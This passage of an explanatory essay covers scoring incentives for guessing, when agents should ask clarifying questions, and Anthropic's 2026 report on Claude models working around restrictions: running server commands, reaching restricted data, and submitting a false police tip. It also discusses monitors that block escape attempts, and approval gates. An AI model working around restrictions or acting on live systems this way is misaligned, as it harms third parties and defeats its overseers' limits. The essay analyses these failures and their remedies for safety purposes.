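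### Why grading rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because of how developers grade them. A model that can't distinguish false statements from facts will produce some false statements. These errors persist because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing.

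Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only when p > k / (1 + k). With k = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With k = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with k = 9 it is 90%.

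Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of established tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination. Their reason also applies to AbstentionBench, because if a company publishes one abstention score beside ten accuracy scores, guessing still improves all the accuracy scores.

Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence that fits this argument in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example answers and human preferences, then declined when training rewarded answers that a program could check. But abstention on questions with missing background had already dropped sharply during training on example answers. The researchers suspect that the examples included too few such questions, a problem that new scoring alone wouldn't fix.

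The argument also applies to agents. Suppose an agent can't finish a task within the limits it has been given, so stopping earns 0 points. A workaround that breaks those limits earns 1 point 30% of the time, and the grader detects the violation in 10% of attempts and deducts 1 point. The workaround is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points on average, so training favours it. Stopping becomes the better choice only if the deduction exceeds 3 points.

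New scoring can't prevent every mistake. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong reading will still act on it, because its confidence is above all of these thresholds.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asks about everything is nearly useless, so it needs a rule for when to ask. The rule for stopping a car after a novelty alarm works here too. The agent should ask when the expected loss from acting on a wrong reading is greater than the loss from interrupting someone. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two customer lists its user means, and asking takes 5 minutes. Drafting a letter for the wrong list would waste 20 minutes, so the expected loss is 2 minutes and the agent should go ahead. Sending the letter to the wrong 500 people might lead to 10 hours of apologies, which raises the expected loss to an hour, so the agent should ask before it sends anything.

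*LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with information removed, concludes that they lack a robust way to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that models used widely different strategies on *LHAW*'s 285 task variants. Some gaps were harmless because the agent could fill them itself, for instance by listing the files in a folder. *LHAW* measures how much each question improves performance but not how much it burdens the user. HiL-Bench, a test described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, penalises agents both for asking needless questions and for failing to ask necessary ones.

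*AM-Bench* (2026) runs the same agent on a complete version of each task and on versions with something missing or ambiguous, so a drop in performance can be traced to that difference. It records separately whether the agent finished, whether it kept to its constraints and whether it asked anyone for information or permission. A test that counted only finished tasks would fail an agent that was correctly waiting for an answer.

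The agent also has to ask about the right thing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined which kinds of missing information were most closely linked to success on 700 underspecified programming tasks. It used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one piece of information over every order in which the pieces could arrive. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither the error message nor a description of the correct behaviour, 30% with the message alone, 50% with the description alone and 70% with both. The message adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 15. The description adds 30 or 40, so its value is 35, and the agent should ask for it first if the user knows the answer.

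#### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when to abstain did raise recall without much needless abstention, but that benchmark counts any expression of doubt, whereas Li and colleagues required a question that produced the missing information.

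They therefore rewarded each question by how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | query and reply) − log P(correct answer | query).

A separate model with fixed weights supplies the probabilities. If the reply to a question raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If the question is vague and the reply raises the probability only to 22%, the gain is about 0.10. A further reward or penalty at the end depends on whether the query was ambiguous. On three question-answering tests, the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat the best rival method, which used a larger model. However, it learned from queries already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and answering questions is simpler than acting on a live system.

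Agents must also choose when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* points out that earlier tests of long tasks didn't vary the timing of questions. If the agent asks early, nothing is half done and the user is probably still available, but the agent may not yet know what it needs. In an online-shop example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks after an action has failed for lack of information. Waiting for a failure is fine when the action is a search, but if the agent refunds the wrong order and the refund goes through, no failure prompts it to ask.

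### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers. The models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

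Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A restriction is about the clearest sign an agent can get that a task doesn't fit, but these models treated it as an obstacle. The grading argument would predict this behavior, though the behavior doesn't prove that grading was the cause.

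In the best-known case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted a tip form as if it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

No restriction seems to have blocked the model here. It probably had the relevant concept, since it could almost certainly have explained what a police tip line is for, but it still treated a real form as an exercise. The people who set up the test could have prevented this without thinking of police forms, for example by running the test on copies of web pages.

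Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after the tip. The company had taken more than two months to discover the tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the behaviour "unacceptable", a word that appears in the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*.

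The order of Anthropic's search may explain part of the delay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, writes that a review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests, looked for the most serious incidents first and later widened to milder ones. In at least one case, the operator of an affected service contacted the company. Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or what share of runs they made up, so the report can't show how often Claude stops when it should. A search for misconduct would find mostly misconduct even if Claude stopped properly 999 times in 1,000.

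Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Like Waymo's withdrawal from the freeways, this works even if the developers don't know the cause of the problem. Until then, however, the company can't test its agents on live websites, which its customers' agents still use. Rijo reports that the new monitoring blocked every case in the report, but the developers already knew about those cases, as with Uber's replay of the Tempe crash.

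### What each remedy costs

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Training can give an agent credit for handing a task back, but the amount of credit affects which tasks it hands back. If an agent gets 0.3 points for handing a task back and 1 for finishing it, it scores best by handing back every task on which it expects to succeed less than 30% of the time, including hard ones it could sometimes have done. If few tasks require a question, most of the agent's questions may be needless, just as most of a novelty detector's alarms are false, and users may well tell it to stop asking.

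An explicit instruction is easier to add because it doesn't require retraining the model. For example, "If you can't do this within these limits, stop and report what blocked you" gives the agent an acceptable way to end a task. This works only if the agent recognises that it is blocked and obeys. A separate monitor can act even if the agent disobeys. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm in a test wastes one run, but ending the task halfway through the shop's database move could leave the orders split.

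Developers can also make an agent's actions reversible. The agent can work on a copy of the files, move documents to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or put emails in a queue that holds them for an hour. This protects against mistakes that neither the agent nor its designers foresaw, because people can restore the old version without knowing what went wrong. It also requires more storage, delays the work, and rules out some tasks, because some actions can't be undone once, for example, a stranger has read an email.

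An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days but takes 81 days to notice a mistaken deletion, the files are lost. The time allowed for undoing an action should therefore be longer than the time it usually takes to discover a problem.

An agent can ask for approval before it takes an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, asks before it publishes, buys or shares personal data. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, doubts that ordinary users can make good decisions about the security risks of such agents. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving everything takes 100 minutes. A tired reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests will probably start to click "yes" without reading. Uber's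 operators showed the same complacency. If the agent asks only about irreversible actions, and 5 of the 200 are irreversible, the approvals take two and a half minutes.

Somebody has to decide which 5 they are, and the agent may judge this badly because submitting a police tip can look much like submitting a search. A cruder rule would require approval for anything sent to a website outside the company. That would have covered the Philadelphia form without any concept of a tip line, but it would also stop the agent at every search box. Developers could exempt a list of known search sites and add to it as requests come in.

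Approval also depends on a person being available. If hundreds of agents hit the same fault at once, their reviewers will fall behind, as Waymo's assistants did during the blackout. Before an agent starts a job with a deadline, its user should decide what it will do if nobody replies. For the expiring insurance policy, the agent might renew the existing cover for the shortest period available.
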